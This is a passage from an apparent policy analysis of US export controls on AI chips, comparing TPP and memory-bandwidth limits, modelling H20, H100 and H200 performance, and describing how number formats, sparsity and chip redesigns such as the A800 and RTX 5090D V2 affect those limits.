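Now suppose 64 users submit the same kind of job together. The arithmetic grows 64-fold, but the chip still reads each weight only once per step for the whole batch. The H100 takes about 71 seconds and the H20 about 350, so the H100 is five times as fast. This comparison is idealised, because the weights and KV caches would take up 185 gigabytes, more memory than either chip has. It also leaves out the time needed to read the caches, which would add 33 seconds for the H100 and 28 for the H20 and cut the H100's lead from 5 times to 3.6.

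The next table includes the caches and tries other lengths of prompt and answer. Times are in seconds, and every chip has as much memory as it needs:

| Users | Prompt (tokens) | Answer (tokens) | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 22.2 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 183 | 213 | 149 |
| 64 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 378 | 104 | 87 |
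| 64 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 665 | 447 | 327 |

The model separates the H100 from the H200, which TPP can't do. The two chips contain the same processor die, as IFP notes, and differ only in memory. But the ranking of the H20 and the H100 depends on the job. The H100 is more than twice as fast at summarising a long document for one user, while the H20 is 16 per cent faster at writing a long answer to a short question.

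The order in the last row is even less certain, because it depends on the formula as well as the job. If the chips overlapped arithmetic and memory reads perfectly, the H20 would take about 380 seconds and the H100 about 400, which reverses the order. Real chips fall somewhere between the two assumptions. A regulator using such a formula would have to choose a job and an overlap assumption, and either choice could decide which of two chips needs a licence.

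### Separate limits joined by "or"

The bills control a chip that exceeds any one limit, and a chip that exceeds any one of the ceilings set by BIS (2026) does not qualify for case-by-case review. Anyone with a datasheet can apply such a rule without having to agree on a typical workload.

Under separate limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, the best legal chip is just below each limit. With limits of 2,400 for TPP and 1,400 gigabytes per second for bandwidth, that chip would take about 56 seconds for the single-user job with the 1,000-token answer, roughly two and a half times as long as the H100 or the H20.

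The weakness is that a chip slightly over the limit on one specification requires a licence even if it is poor on the other. A chip with a TPP of 500 and a bandwidth of 1,450 gigabytes per second would take about 74 seconds to do the job and would require a licence, while the faster chip that takes 56 seconds would not. Such errors reduce sales without adding much security, although few makers are likely to build such a lopsided chip by accident.

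### Separate limits joined by "and"

A rule could instead control only chips that exceed both limits. This would leave specialised products alone, which is attractive if the aim is to restrict as little trade as possible. The 2022 rule worked this way, and Nvidia's A800 fell outside it. This gap would matter more for memory, because a buyer can combine two specialised chips. Suppose that BIS controlled only chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and a bandwidth of at least 1,400. A chip with the H100's full arithmetic and a bandwidth of 1,300 would be legal, and so would the H20. An operator could run prefill on the first chip in less than a second and decode on the H20 in about 18. The pair would finish the job in about 19 seconds, plus a moment to transfer the KV cache, while a single H100 takes 22. The operator would have to buy two chips, but each could start on another user's request while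 the other worked.

### A sum of DRAM and interconnect bandwidth

The bills add DRAM bandwidth to interconnect bandwidth and leave out arithmetic, so their sum can only supplement a TPP limit. A practical advantage of the sum is that traffic to distant memory adds the same amount whether the exporter classes it as DRAM or interconnect bandwidth.

As a measure of AI performance, though, it treats a gigabyte per second over a link as equal to one from memory, and in decode the two are very far from equal. When eight chips share the 70-billion-weight model, each must read about 8.75 gigabytes of weights per token. They also have to combine their partial results twice in every layer. Kundu, Guo and colleagues, in *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training*, give a formula for this exchange when the chips pass data around a ring:

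time = 2K(N − 1) ÷ (N × link bandwidth) + 2 × latency × (N − 1)

Here K is the amount of data to combine, N is the number of chips, and latency is the fixed delay each time one chip sends data to the next. For one token of a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, K is about 16 kilobytes. Over all 80 layers, each chip sends less than 5 megabytes, almost two thousand times less than it reads from memory. Kundu and colleagues point out that latency can matter in inference because the chips exchange so little data, but is negligible in training because they exchange far more.

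A chip with fast memory and slow links can have the same sum as one with slow memory and fast links, even though the first is better for decode and the second is better for training across many chips. A regulator could weight memory speed and link speed differently, but the right weights for decode would be far from the right ones for training.

### A ratio of bandwidth to TPP

Dividing memory bandwidth by TPP measures how much bandwidth a chip has relative to its processing performance. The H20 has 1.69 gigabytes per second for each point of TPP, the H200 has 0.30 and the H100 has 0.21, so a cap of 1 would catch only the H20 among these three. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the chip, so splitting one H20 into four small chips would not avoid the cap, though it could bring each chip under an absolute bandwidth limit.

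A ratio used alone gives the wrong incentive. If Nvidia doubled the H20's arithmetic, the ratio would fall to 0.84 and the chip would pass, even though it would be a better chip. Nvidia's V100 from 2017 has a ratio of 0.45, twice the H100's, but is much slower in both arithmetic and memory. A ratio makes sense only alongside a limit on TPP, which is how performance density is already used.

### A single formula

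BIS could use the time model as the legal test. Suppose it controlled every chip that finished the single-user job in less than 30 seconds. The H20, at 23 seconds, would need a licence. A chip with the H100's arithmetic and a bandwidth of 2,400 gigabytes per second would take 31 seconds and would not need one. Yet with 64 users this uncontrolled chip would take about 125 seconds, a third of the H20's 378. To avoid the licence requirement, a designer would cut whatever the test job needed most while keeping the performance that customers needed.

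BIS could close that gap by testing chips on more than one job and controlling any chip that was fast at either a prefill job or a single-user decode job. But prefill depends almost entirely on arithmetic and single-user decode on bandwidth, so the result would be nearly the same as setting separate limits on TPP and bandwidth and controlling any chip that exceeded either one. Separate limits are simpler and would work nearly as well, as long as the regulator is equally concerned about both stages.

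Governments have used composite formulas to rate computers before. In the 1980s the Western allies used "processing data rate", measured in millions of bits per second. Composite theoretical performance (CTP) replaced it in the early 1990s, as machines with many processors became more common. CTP adjusted each processor's speed for the length of the numbers it handled, then added the processors together at a discount. For processors that did not share memory, the discount depended partly on the speed of their links, so CTP combined arithmetic with data movement. In April 2006 BIS (2006) replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), to carry out a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. APP ignores link speeds and counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more (Law Insider, *adjusted peak performance definition*).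 It multiplies each processor's peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors, the type in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. These weights suggest that officials wanted to keep control of specialised scientific machines as ordinary processors became fast and widely available. APP is easier to calculate than CTP, but its 64-bit arithmetic has little to do with modern AI, and in 2022 BIS wrote a separate measure for AI chips.

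### A measured benchmark

BIS could also set a limit in tokens per second, measured by having a laboratory run a standard language model on each chip. This test would capture effects that no datasheet shows, such as poor cooling or badly designed caches. The score would still depend on the choice of workload, and it would now also depend on the software used to run the model.

Zhang and colleagues found that on one matrix multiplication of the kind that decode uses, an Nvidia A100 reached about half of its roofline speed and AMD's MI210 less than a quarter. They suggest that the makers' software libraries don't always choose the best way to divide up the work. If AMD later improved its library, the MI210 could run that task twice as fast with no change to the chip. In Chen's tests, one software feature shortened the H100's time per token by a fifth. A chip that passed its benchmark could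 therefore exceed the limit a year later, when thousands were already in China. A maker that wanted a licence would also have no reason to finish its best software before the test.

The laboratory also needs a finished chip, but designers have to know years earlier what they may build. A simulator would let them check a design in advance. LLMCompass takes about 16 minutes to model a four-chip server running GPT-3, but its average error for decode is 7.5 per cent, too large for makers that design to within 1 or 2 per cent of a limit. The laboratories that certify exports under the January rule check specifications instead. Benchmarks would be more useful to BIS when it sets the limits on those specifications, because differences in measured speed among chips with similar specifications would show what the limits leave out.

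## How do number formats and sparsity change what a memory limit means?

A bandwidth limit caps how many bytes a chip can read per second, but how many tokens those bytes produce depends on the model. Developers have cut the bytes read per token by storing weights in fewer bits and by building models that use only part of their weights or cached text at each step. Most of these changes also affect how much work a TPP limit allows, and some increase the memory a model needs.

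### Precision and TPP

Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a chip that runs twice as fast when the bit length halves keeps the same TPP. For example, Nvidia rates its Blackwell chip at 5,000 trillion dense operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 10,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, and both speeds give a TPP of 40,000.

Blackwell Ultra, the next version, breaks the pattern. Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed to 15,000 trillion operations per second but left its 8-bit speed at 5,000 trillion, so its TPP is 60,000 in 4-bit and 40,000 in 8-bit. BIS uses the higher figure. Memory bandwidth is 8 terabytes per second on both chips. The version in Nvidia's B300 servers is slightly slower. Nvidia lists 108,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for eight chips, which gives each a TPP of 54,000. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* also reports 1.5 times the previous generation's speed for 4-bit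 numbers and no gain for 8-bit or 16-bit ones.

Nvidia's newer Rubin chip breaks the pattern at a different point, between 16 and 8 bits. Nvidia gives dense speeds of 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. The TPP scores are 64,000, 140,000 and 140,000, so a regulator who looked only at 16-bit speed would miss more than half of Rubin's TPP.

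Because the highest score counts, extra 4-bit speed can force a designer to reduce 8-bit speed. If Nvidia scaled Blackwell Ultra down to fit under a TPP of 2,400, the chip could do almost 600 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but fewer than 200 trillion 8-bit ones, about a third less than the H20. If customers mainly wanted 8-bit arithmetic, Nvidia would do better to disable the extra 4-bit speed.

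The same TPP limit also allows four times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If a model works equally well in both formats, the 4-bit version can process prompts up to four times as fast.

### Precision and bandwidth

Halving the bits per weight halves both the memory a model occupies and the data a chip must read for each token. The table below shows the maximum decode speeds for one user on a chip with 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the limit in the GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH bills. These figures leave out the KV cache and assume the whole model fits in the chip's memory. The second model has the dimensions of DeepSeek V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights that uses 37 billion of them for each token.

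| Model | Bits per weight | Gigabytes read per token | Tokens per second | Gigabytes to store the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion weights | 16 | 140 | 10 | 140 |
| Dense, 70 billion weights | 8 | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| Dense, 70 billion weights | 4 | 35 | 40 | 35 |
| Mixture of experts, 37 of 671 billion active | 8 | 37 | 38 | 671 |
| Mixture of experts, 37 of 671 billion active | 4 | 18.5 | 76 | 336 |

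The same bandwidth gives 10 tokens per second in the first row and 76 in the last. To get 76 tokens per second from the dense 16-bit model, a buyer would need about 10,600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth.

A chip can benefit from 4-bit weights without supporting 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia added native support for formats below 8 bits in its 2024 Tensor Cores, which are newer than those in the H20 and H200. Software for these older chips can store weights in 4 bits and expand them to 8 or 16 bits on the processor die. This saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't change the speed of the arithmetic or the chip's TPP. The expansion takes some time, and badly written software can lose much of the gain.

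Real 4-bit models are also somewhat larger than the table suggests. A 4-bit number has at most sixteen possible values, so each block of weights needs a scale factor to stretch those values to the block's range. In NVFP4, Nvidia's format, 16 weights share an 8-bit scale. *Replay the Curvature* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at about 4.5 bits per weight, and the extra size lowers the 76 tokens per second to about 67. MXFP4, an open format that AMD's chips also support, has one scale for every 32 weights and takes about 4.25 bits per weight.

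### Accuracy at 4 bits

These gains matter only if the model still gives good answers. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian and Panferov, 2025) found that both formats performed worse than promised when developers converted finished models. MXFP4 did worse because its scales must be powers of two, which causes large rounding errors.

Later work closed much of this gap. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that two changes to the conversion method cut MXFP4's average disadvantage against NVFP4 from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent. NVFP4 also has a second scale for each whole grid of weights. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026), adding such a scale to MXFP4 generally lowered average accuracy, though it improved results on some individual tests. For example, it raised an 8-billion-weight Llama model's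 score on a set of school mathematics problems from 79.6 to 81.9 per cent.

The loss also depends on the task. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), a team at Nvidia, compared 16-bit models with two kinds of NVFP4 copy. They made the first by simple conversion. For the second, they trained the 4-bit model to imitate the original's output probabilities, a method called distillation. These are some of their scores:

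| Model | Test | 16-bit | 4-bit, converted | 4-bit, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1, 49 billion weights | Competition mathematics | 46.0 | 32.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama Nemotron Super V1, 49 billion weights | Following instructions | 87.5 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion weights | Competition mathematics | 89.1 | 85.0 | 87.9 |
| Nemotron Nano V2, 9 billion weights | Advanced science questions | 64.0 | 59.0 | 62.7 |

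Simple conversion lowered the 49-billion-weight model's mathematics score by almost a third but hardly affected how well it followed instructions. Distillation recovered nearly all of the loss using only about 300 million tokens of training data, a tiny fraction of what pre-training uses.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar difference between tasks. In NVFP4, Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.8 percentage points on school mathematics and 1.3 on a test of general knowledge. Each test had only 200 questions, and the 1.3-point loss is within the margin of error.

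Larger models seem to lose less accuracy. Ding and colleagues improved the choice of scales without retraining, and Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese open model, kept 99.35 per cent of its 16-bit accuracy, averaged over seven tests. Llama 3.3 70B kept 100.84 per cent, and the excess is presumably noise. Xin and colleagues also report that simple conversion works well for very large models.

Some developers now release their models in these formats. OpenAI's gpt-oss models come in MXFP4, and Nvidia has published NVFP4 versions of several Nemotron models. A regulator estimating how fast a large model can run under a bandwidth limit should therefore count about half a byte per weight. Assuming two bytes, which was sensible when BIS wrote the first chip rules in 2022, would now understate the speed by a factor of three or four.

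### Structured sparsity

Since 2020 Nvidia's Tensor Cores have been able to skip some zeros. This works only when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. It doubles the advertised speed on most Nvidia chips, but the developer must first set half of the weights to zero and usually retrain the model to limit the loss of accuracy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security leaves sparsity's speedup out of TPP by counting only dense operations. The distinction is easy to miss on a datasheet. Nvidia's main "inference" figure for Rubin is 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which a footnote marks as sparse. Using that figure would give a TPP of 200,000 instead of 140,000. The chipmaker Qualcomm (2025) says it usually quotes dense speeds because they reflect the hardware's true performance. It presents lower precision as an alternative to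 sparsity for making models more efficient.

Structured sparsity also saves memory. For every four weights, the chip stores two values and a short code for their positions. With 16-bit weights, this takes 36 bits instead of 64, so a model that tolerates the pruning can decode up to 1.8 times as fast at the same bandwidth. With 8-bit weights, it takes 20 bits instead of 32, and the maximum speedup is 1.6 times. A bandwidth limit has no equivalent of the dense-only rule, because it applies to the bytes a chip can move per second, whatever they represent.

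### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its weights, because each new token may use different experts. In the 1,400-gigabyte example, the 8-bit mixture reads about half as much data per token as the dense 70-billion-weight model but needs almost ten times as much memory.

The reading advantage shrinks as more users share the chip, because their tokens need different experts. If DeepSeek V3 chose each token's 8 of 256 experts at random, the share of experts that at least one user needs would be

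1 − (31 ÷ 32)ᵇ

where b is the number of users. About 16.5 billion of the model's weights would be common to all tokens, and the experts would make up the rest. With 8-bit weights, this gives:

| Users | Share of experts read | Gigabytes read per step | Saving compared with reading every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent | 37 | 18-fold |
| 8 | 22 per cent | 163 | 4.1-fold |
| 32 | 64 per cent | 434 | 1.5-fold |
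| 128 | 98 per cent | 660 | 1.02-fold |

In practice the choice of experts isn't random, and users who ask about similar subjects probably share more experts than this. Even so, most of the saving is gone once there are a few dozen users. The weights need 671 gigabytes of memory in every row.

The number of users also affects how to read published estimates. Davies and colleagues calculate that eight of their baseline chips would give a single user of DeepSeek V3 52 tokens per second. Their formula appears to include the time to read the entire model at every step, which is about right for a large batch. If the chips read only the 37 billion active weights, the maximum would be about 865 tokens per second, though delays between chips would make a real system much slower.

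Newer models activate an even smaller share of their weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model of the same name with 552 billion weights in its main network and 196 billion in a component called Engram. The model activates 16 billion weights per token during decode. It is 11 per cent larger than V3 in total but uses less than half as many weights per token. At 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, its single-user ceiling is about 88 tokens per second with 8-bit weights and 175 with 4-bit weights.

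The model also needs less arithmetic to process prompts. Most prompt tokens skip part of the network, so prefill activates only 8 billion weights per token. A chip can therefore process more text under a given TPP limit.

### Sparse attention and smaller KV caches

Developers can reduce the bandwidth that KV caches use with long texts by storing less data for each earlier token, or by having the model read only the tokens that seem relevant. The second method, sparse attention, usually does not reduce the amount of data stored, because the model may need different earlier tokens at the next step.

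Take the dense 70-billion-weight model in 4-bit form, with one user and 128,000 tokens of text. The weights take 35 gigabytes, and the cache, for a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, takes 42 gigabytes in 16-bit form. At 1,400 gigabytes per second, the ceilings are:

| Cache | Gigabytes stored | Gigabytes of cache read per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 42 | 42 | 18 |
| 8-bit | 21 | 21 | 25 |
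| 4-bit | 10.5 | 10.5 | 31 |
| 8-bit, with one token in ten read | 21 | 2.1 | 38 |

The last row is slightly generous because it leaves out the work of choosing which tokens to read. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reduces this work by having some layers search only among candidates that an earlier layer picked. It also saves memory capacity by sharing part of the cache between layers and storing the main cache in 4 bits.

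DeepSeek had already made its caches much smaller in V3, which stores one compressed record per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values. By Davies and colleagues' figures, each extra user with 128,000 tokens of text adds about 4.3 gigabytes on V3, compared with about 31.5 on Llama 3 405B. The chip uses each byte of V3's compressed cache in more calculations, which probably explains why they found about twice as many operations per byte for V3 as for Llama. This compression reduces the demand on memory, so arithmetic is more likely to be the limit.

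### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding aims to produce several tokens per user, instead of one, each time the chip reads the weights. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together, much as it would process a short prompt. The large model keeps the predictions before the first wrong one and replaces that one with the correct token. Standard versions don't reduce the quality of the answer, because the large model's check determines which tokens are kept.

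If the small model makes k guesses, and each has the same chance a of being right, the average number of tokens per check is

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

If the system guesses four tokens ahead and each guess has an 80 per cent chance of being accepted, each pass through the model produces about 3.4 tokens on average. For the dense 70-billion-weight model in 8-bit form, this raises the ceiling at 1,400 gigabytes per second from 20 tokens per second to 67, before accounting for the time spent on guessing.

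When speculative decoding has the chip process five tokens per user at each step, the chip does about five times as much arithmetic. This adds almost no time while the arithmetic units are idle, but the idle capacity runs out sooner when more users share the chip. The crossover batch falls from 37 users to about 7 on the H20 and from 295 to about 59 on the H100. Speculative decoding therefore favours chips with a high TPP.

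Mixture-of-experts models gain less when there are few users. For a single user, five tokens processed together would need about 15 per cent of DeepSeek V3's experts if the choices were random, so the chip would read 113 gigabytes instead of 37. Divided by 3.4 tokens, that is about 33 gigabytes per token, a saving of only a tenth. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, which would increase the saving. With 128 users, the chip already reads nearly every expert, so checking the extra guesses adds almost no reading.

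DeepSeek has built several generations of its models to predict additional tokens. V3 includes modules for this, and V4 keeps them unchanged (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). V4.1-Flash replaces them with DSpark, a separately trained guessing system. Nvidia used the same kind of multi-token prediction as V3 in the figure it advertises for DeepSeek-R1 on Blackwell Ultra, $0.24 per million tokens at 102 tokens per second per user.

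### What this means for each limit

In the next table, a change is "looser" if it lets a buyer do more under a fixed per-chip limit and "tighter" if it lets the buyer do less.

| Change | TPP limit | Bandwidth limit | Capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | Same | Looser | Looser |
| 4-bit weights and arithmetic | Looser | Looser | Looser |
| Structured sparsity | Looser | Looser | Looser |
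| Mixture of experts, compared with a dense model of the same total size | Looser | Much looser with few users | Same |
| Mixture of experts, compared with a dense model of the same active size | Same | Same with one user, tighter with many | Much tighter |
| Sparse attention | Looser for long texts | Looser for long texts | Same |
| 4-bit KV cache | Same | Looser for long texts | Looser |
| Speculative decoding | Tighter | Looser | Slightly tighter |

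Low-precision number formats and sparsity weaken bandwidth limits the most. The dense 16-bit model generates 10 tokens per second at 1,400 gigabytes per second. To hold the 4-bit mixture-of-experts model to the same speed, a regulator would have to lower the limit to 185 gigabytes per second. That is less than a third of the memory bandwidth of AMD's EPYC 9005 server processors, so the limit would cover a lot of ordinary hardware.

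Storing weights in fewer bits speeds up single-user decode on the H20 and the H100 by about the same factor, so the H20 keeps its lead. Regulators can therefore still use bandwidth to rank chips for this kind of work, but they can't assume that a given bandwidth always yields the same AI performance.

Capacity matters more for mixtures of experts, even though 4-bit formats halve the memory they need. Qualcomm's AI200 card, with 768 gigabytes of memory, could hold all of DeepSeek V3 in 8-bit form and have nearly 100 gigabytes left for caches. If such a card read its memory at 400 gigabytes per second, far below every proposed limit, it could generate at most about 11 tokens per second for one user, or 22 with 4-bit weights.

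## How could chip designers work around a memory limit?

A card like Qualcomm's AI200 may escape a bandwidth limit because its designers chose cheap memory for reasons unrelated to the limit. Since 2022, Nvidia has repeatedly responded to new US limits by deliberately designing chips for China that fall just below them. A memory limit would give other designers the same incentive.

### Chips that Nvidia has already redesigned

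| Chip | Limit | Chip's own figure | Unmodified chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Links, 600 gigabytes per second | 400 | 600 (A100) |
| H800 | Links, 600 gigabytes per second | 400, or 300 according to CSIS | 900 (H100) |
| H20 | TPP, 2,400 | 2,368 | 15,832 (H100) |
| RTX Pro 6000D | DRAM bandwidth, 1,400 gigabytes per second | About 1,398 | 1,792 (RTX Pro 6000) |
| RTX 5090D V2 | DRAM bandwidth, 1,400 gigabytes per second | 1,344 | 1,792 (RTX 5090D) |

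The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule applied to chips with enough computing power that also "have or are programmable to have" links of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Traffic to volatile memory, which includes DRAM and SRAM, didn't count toward that threshold. Within about a month, Chinese server makers were advertising Nvidia's A800. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, found a distributor's specifications that listed its link speed as 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test, addressing the rule's "programmable" wording.

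An analyst told Lee that slower links were a clear downgrade for data centres with thousands of chips. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that some chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones, and it dropped the link test. CSIS adds that makers could understate link speeds or sell chips with "configurable" speeds for buyers to adjust later. The rule already covered adjustable chips on paper, but BIS took each chip's speed from the maker's manual or brochure, so the rule depended on the maker's claims.

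CSIS also quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, who warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." BIS took about eleven months to control the A800. The H20, which had reduced arithmetic performance but full-speed memory, remained legal for about 17 months after it was first reported.

#### The RTX Pro 6000D

After the April 2025 letters, Nvidia had to cut memory speed. Early reports gave different speeds for the RTX Pro 6000D. heise online's *Cat and mouse* gave an expected speed of 1,700 to 1,800 gigabytes per second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly preparing RTX 6000D for Chinese market* gave about 1,100 and treated the RTX 6000D and the RTX Pro 6000D as different cards. Nvidia has published no formal specifications, but Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China* cites several sources for about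 1,398. The Reuters story in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (2025) gives the same number, so it is the best available figure.

The RTX Pro 6000 has 16 memory channels of 112 gigabytes per second each. Twelve channels would give 1,344 gigabytes per second and thirteen would give 1,456, so Nvidia couldn't have reduced the bandwidth to 1,398 by disabling channels alone. It must also have slowed the memory or used slower memory chips.

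The RTX Pro 6000D sold poorly. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* summarises a Reuters report that it cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) and was slower in tests than an RTX 5090, which Chinese buyers could get on the grey market for less than half the price. The H20 orders that IFP reported work out at about $12,300 per chip. To match one H20's memory bandwidth, a buyer would need three RTX Pro 6000Ds for $21,000, about 70 per cent more. The limit seems to have made bandwidth more expensive for buyers who obey the law. Weak sales alone are poor evidence of this, because China told its largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips at around the same time.

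#### The RTX 5090D V2

The RTX 5090D was already a gaming card for China with reduced AI performance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* lists its speed as 2,375 trillion operations per second, compared with 3,352 for the RTX 5090. These are 4-bit speeds with zeros skipped, so the dense speed is half as high and the TPP is 4,750, just below the 4,800 at which 3A090 stops exempting gaming cards.

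The RTX 5090D's memory still ran at 1,792 gigabytes per second. Wccftech's *GeForce RTX 5090D Is Reportedly Getting Banned In China In Q2* reported that the April limits would end its sale. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced it with the RTX 5090D V2, which has four of its 16 memory channels disabled. This cut the bandwidth to 1,344 gigabytes per second and the capacity from 32 to 24 gigabytes, but left the arithmetic performance and the $2,299 price unchanged. Gamers lost very little, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export restrictions force Galax to build cutdown RTX 5090D V2 HOF*. In May 2026 Chinese customs stopped approving imports of the V2, as Peddie reported in *Second best not good enough, says China*.

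### More chips with less bandwidth each

The limits apply to each chip, so a designer can divide the bandwidth among several chips. Suppose Nvidia replaced the H20 with three chips, each with a third of its processing performance, die area and memory. Each would have a TPP of about 790 and a memory bandwidth of 1,333 gigabytes per second, below every published or proposed limit.

If the three chips share a 70-billion-weight model in 8-bit form, each reads 23.3 gigabytes per token. That takes 17.5 milliseconds, the same time one H20 takes to read the whole model. The three chips must also combine their results twice in each of the model's 80 layers. These exchanges carry so little data that even slow links can handle them, but at 10 to 20 microseconds per exchange, the delays add 1.6 to 3.2 milliseconds to each token, or 9 to 18 per cent.

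Real losses can be larger. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) ran Llama 70B on four H100s with 32 users and found that decode used only 32 per cent of peak memory bandwidth. In separate tests, the H100 reached its full bandwidth only when it read more than about a gigabyte at a time. One layer of Llama 70B is about 0.9 gigabytes, and splitting it among chips makes each read smaller.

Under the January 2026 definitions, BIS would assess each of the three chips separately, and all three would pass. The result is less clear if the three dies share one package. The definition refers to "the IC" (integrated circuit), so an exporter could argue that each die is a separate circuit and count only the memory attached to it.

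BIS could treat a package of several dies as a single circuit, because its control list includes "multichip" circuits. Its notes on distant memory would also cover a die that reads its neighbour's memory, but not a die that reads only its own memory and passes on the results.

Adiletta and colleagues propose a processor package with four small processor dies and eight memory stacks. Each core keeps its own share of the weights and sends only results to the others. If each stack supplied 256 gigabytes per second, as in their example, the package would have a total memory bandwidth of 2,048 gigabytes per second, or 512 per die. The package would exceed a limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, but the individual dies would not.

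### Memory that is not DRAM

The January rule and the bills limit only DRAM bandwidth, so they don't cover SRAM. The first Groq chip needs a licence only because its TPP is 6,000.

In single-user decode, at two operations per byte, a chip needs 160 trillion 8-bit operations per second to keep up with the 80,000 gigabytes per second of SRAM bandwidth on Groq's chip. That is a TPP of 1,280, which is below the lowest threshold in 3A090. A designer could therefore cut the Groq chip's arithmetic by almost 80 per cent without slowing single-user decode, and no published or proposed limit on TPP or DRAM bandwidth would cover the result.

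The drawback of SRAM is its low capacity. At 230 megabytes per chip, a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needs just over 300 chips. Adiletta and colleagues argue that SRAM's low density raises cost, power use and the amount of supporting equipment. They note that even Cerebras, whose processors are each the size of a silicon wafer, needs four of them for a model with 70 billion weights.

Peng (2025) is more optimistic in a doctoral thesis, *Methodologies and Architectures for AI Inference Hardware*, which proposes Chiplet Cloud, a design that holds all of a model's weights in on-chip memory across many small chips. Peng estimates that, with chip design costs included, it would cut the cost per token 97-fold for GPT-3 compared with Nvidia's A100, and 18-fold for Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM compared with the TPU v4. The estimates come from modelling rather than working hardware, and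 the A100 and TPU v4 date from the start of the decade, so the advantage over current products would be smaller. But the estimates suggest that on-chip memory could be economical for a company that serves one model to a great many users. Peng found the lowest costs with dies of less than 200 square millimetres, which are also more likely to stay under limits that apply to each chip.

Flash memory, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, is another alternative to DRAM. It stores much more data per die and keeps the data without power. Ma and Patterson list high-bandwidth flash as a research direction and suggest it could hold ten times as much as HBM at a similar bandwidth. SanDisk and SK Hynix announced in 2025 that they would develop high-bandwidth flash together.

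Flash is slow to write and wears out with repeated writing. This matters little for weights, which rarely change, but it makes flash unsuitable for KV caches, which grow with every token. A designer could put the weights in flash and the caches in a small amount of DRAM. The 70-billion-weight model's weights take 70 gigabytes, and the cache for one user's 10,000-token conversation takes 1.64 gigabytes. In that case, flash would supply 98 per cent of the bytes read per token, and none of that would count as DRAM bandwidth.

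### DRAM stacked on the processor

Bonding DRAM directly on top of the processor shortens the connections between them and allows many more of them. Besides Chiplet Cloud, Peng's thesis describes ChronoStack, which adds a fast layer of this stacked DRAM to a chip that also has ordinary DRAM. Some steps in serving a model are limited by arithmetic and leave the main memory partly idle. During these steps, ChronoStack copies the KV cache for the next step into the stacked layer. The chip then reads the cache from that layer and later writes back only the small amount of new data.

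The January definition would still cover this design, because it counts both the fast layer and the main memory. The processor would also have to run cooler, since the DRAM above it tolerates heat poorly, and the stack can hold only as much memory as fits above the die.

The definition may not cover DRAM made on the processor die. It refers to bandwidth between the circuit and "DRAM ICs", and memory on the same die is not a separate circuit. IBM used such "embedded" DRAM for the caches of several generations of its POWER server processors. The gap is minor for now, because embedded DRAM is denser than SRAM but still holds far too little for a large model's weights.

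### DRAM at the end of a link

The January rule lets an exporter count distant memory as interconnect bandwidth, which is not capped. Some existing products already use memory this way. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe Nvidia's "superchips", which combine a CPU with one or two GPUs. In one of them, Grace Hopper, the GPU can read the CPU's DRAM over a link of 900 gigabytes per second.

Reading remote memory over a link adds less bandwidth than the link's quoted speed, because that figure is the sum of both directions. A link rated at 900 gigabytes per second delivers at most 450 to the GPU. Blackwell's links to other GPUs are rated at 1,800 gigabytes per second. If a chip just under the January memory-bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second used links as fast as Blackwell's entirely to read remote memory, it would gain 900 gigabytes per second, or 14 per cent, but would have no link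 capacity left for working with other chips.

The GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH bills leave less room because they limit the sum of DRAM and link bandwidth to 1,700 gigabytes per second. A chip just below the DRAM limit of 1,400 can have links of just under 300, which bring in at most 150. The chip can then receive up to 1,550 gigabytes per second from DRAM and links together, 11 per cent more than the DRAM limit.

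### Separate chips for prefill and decode

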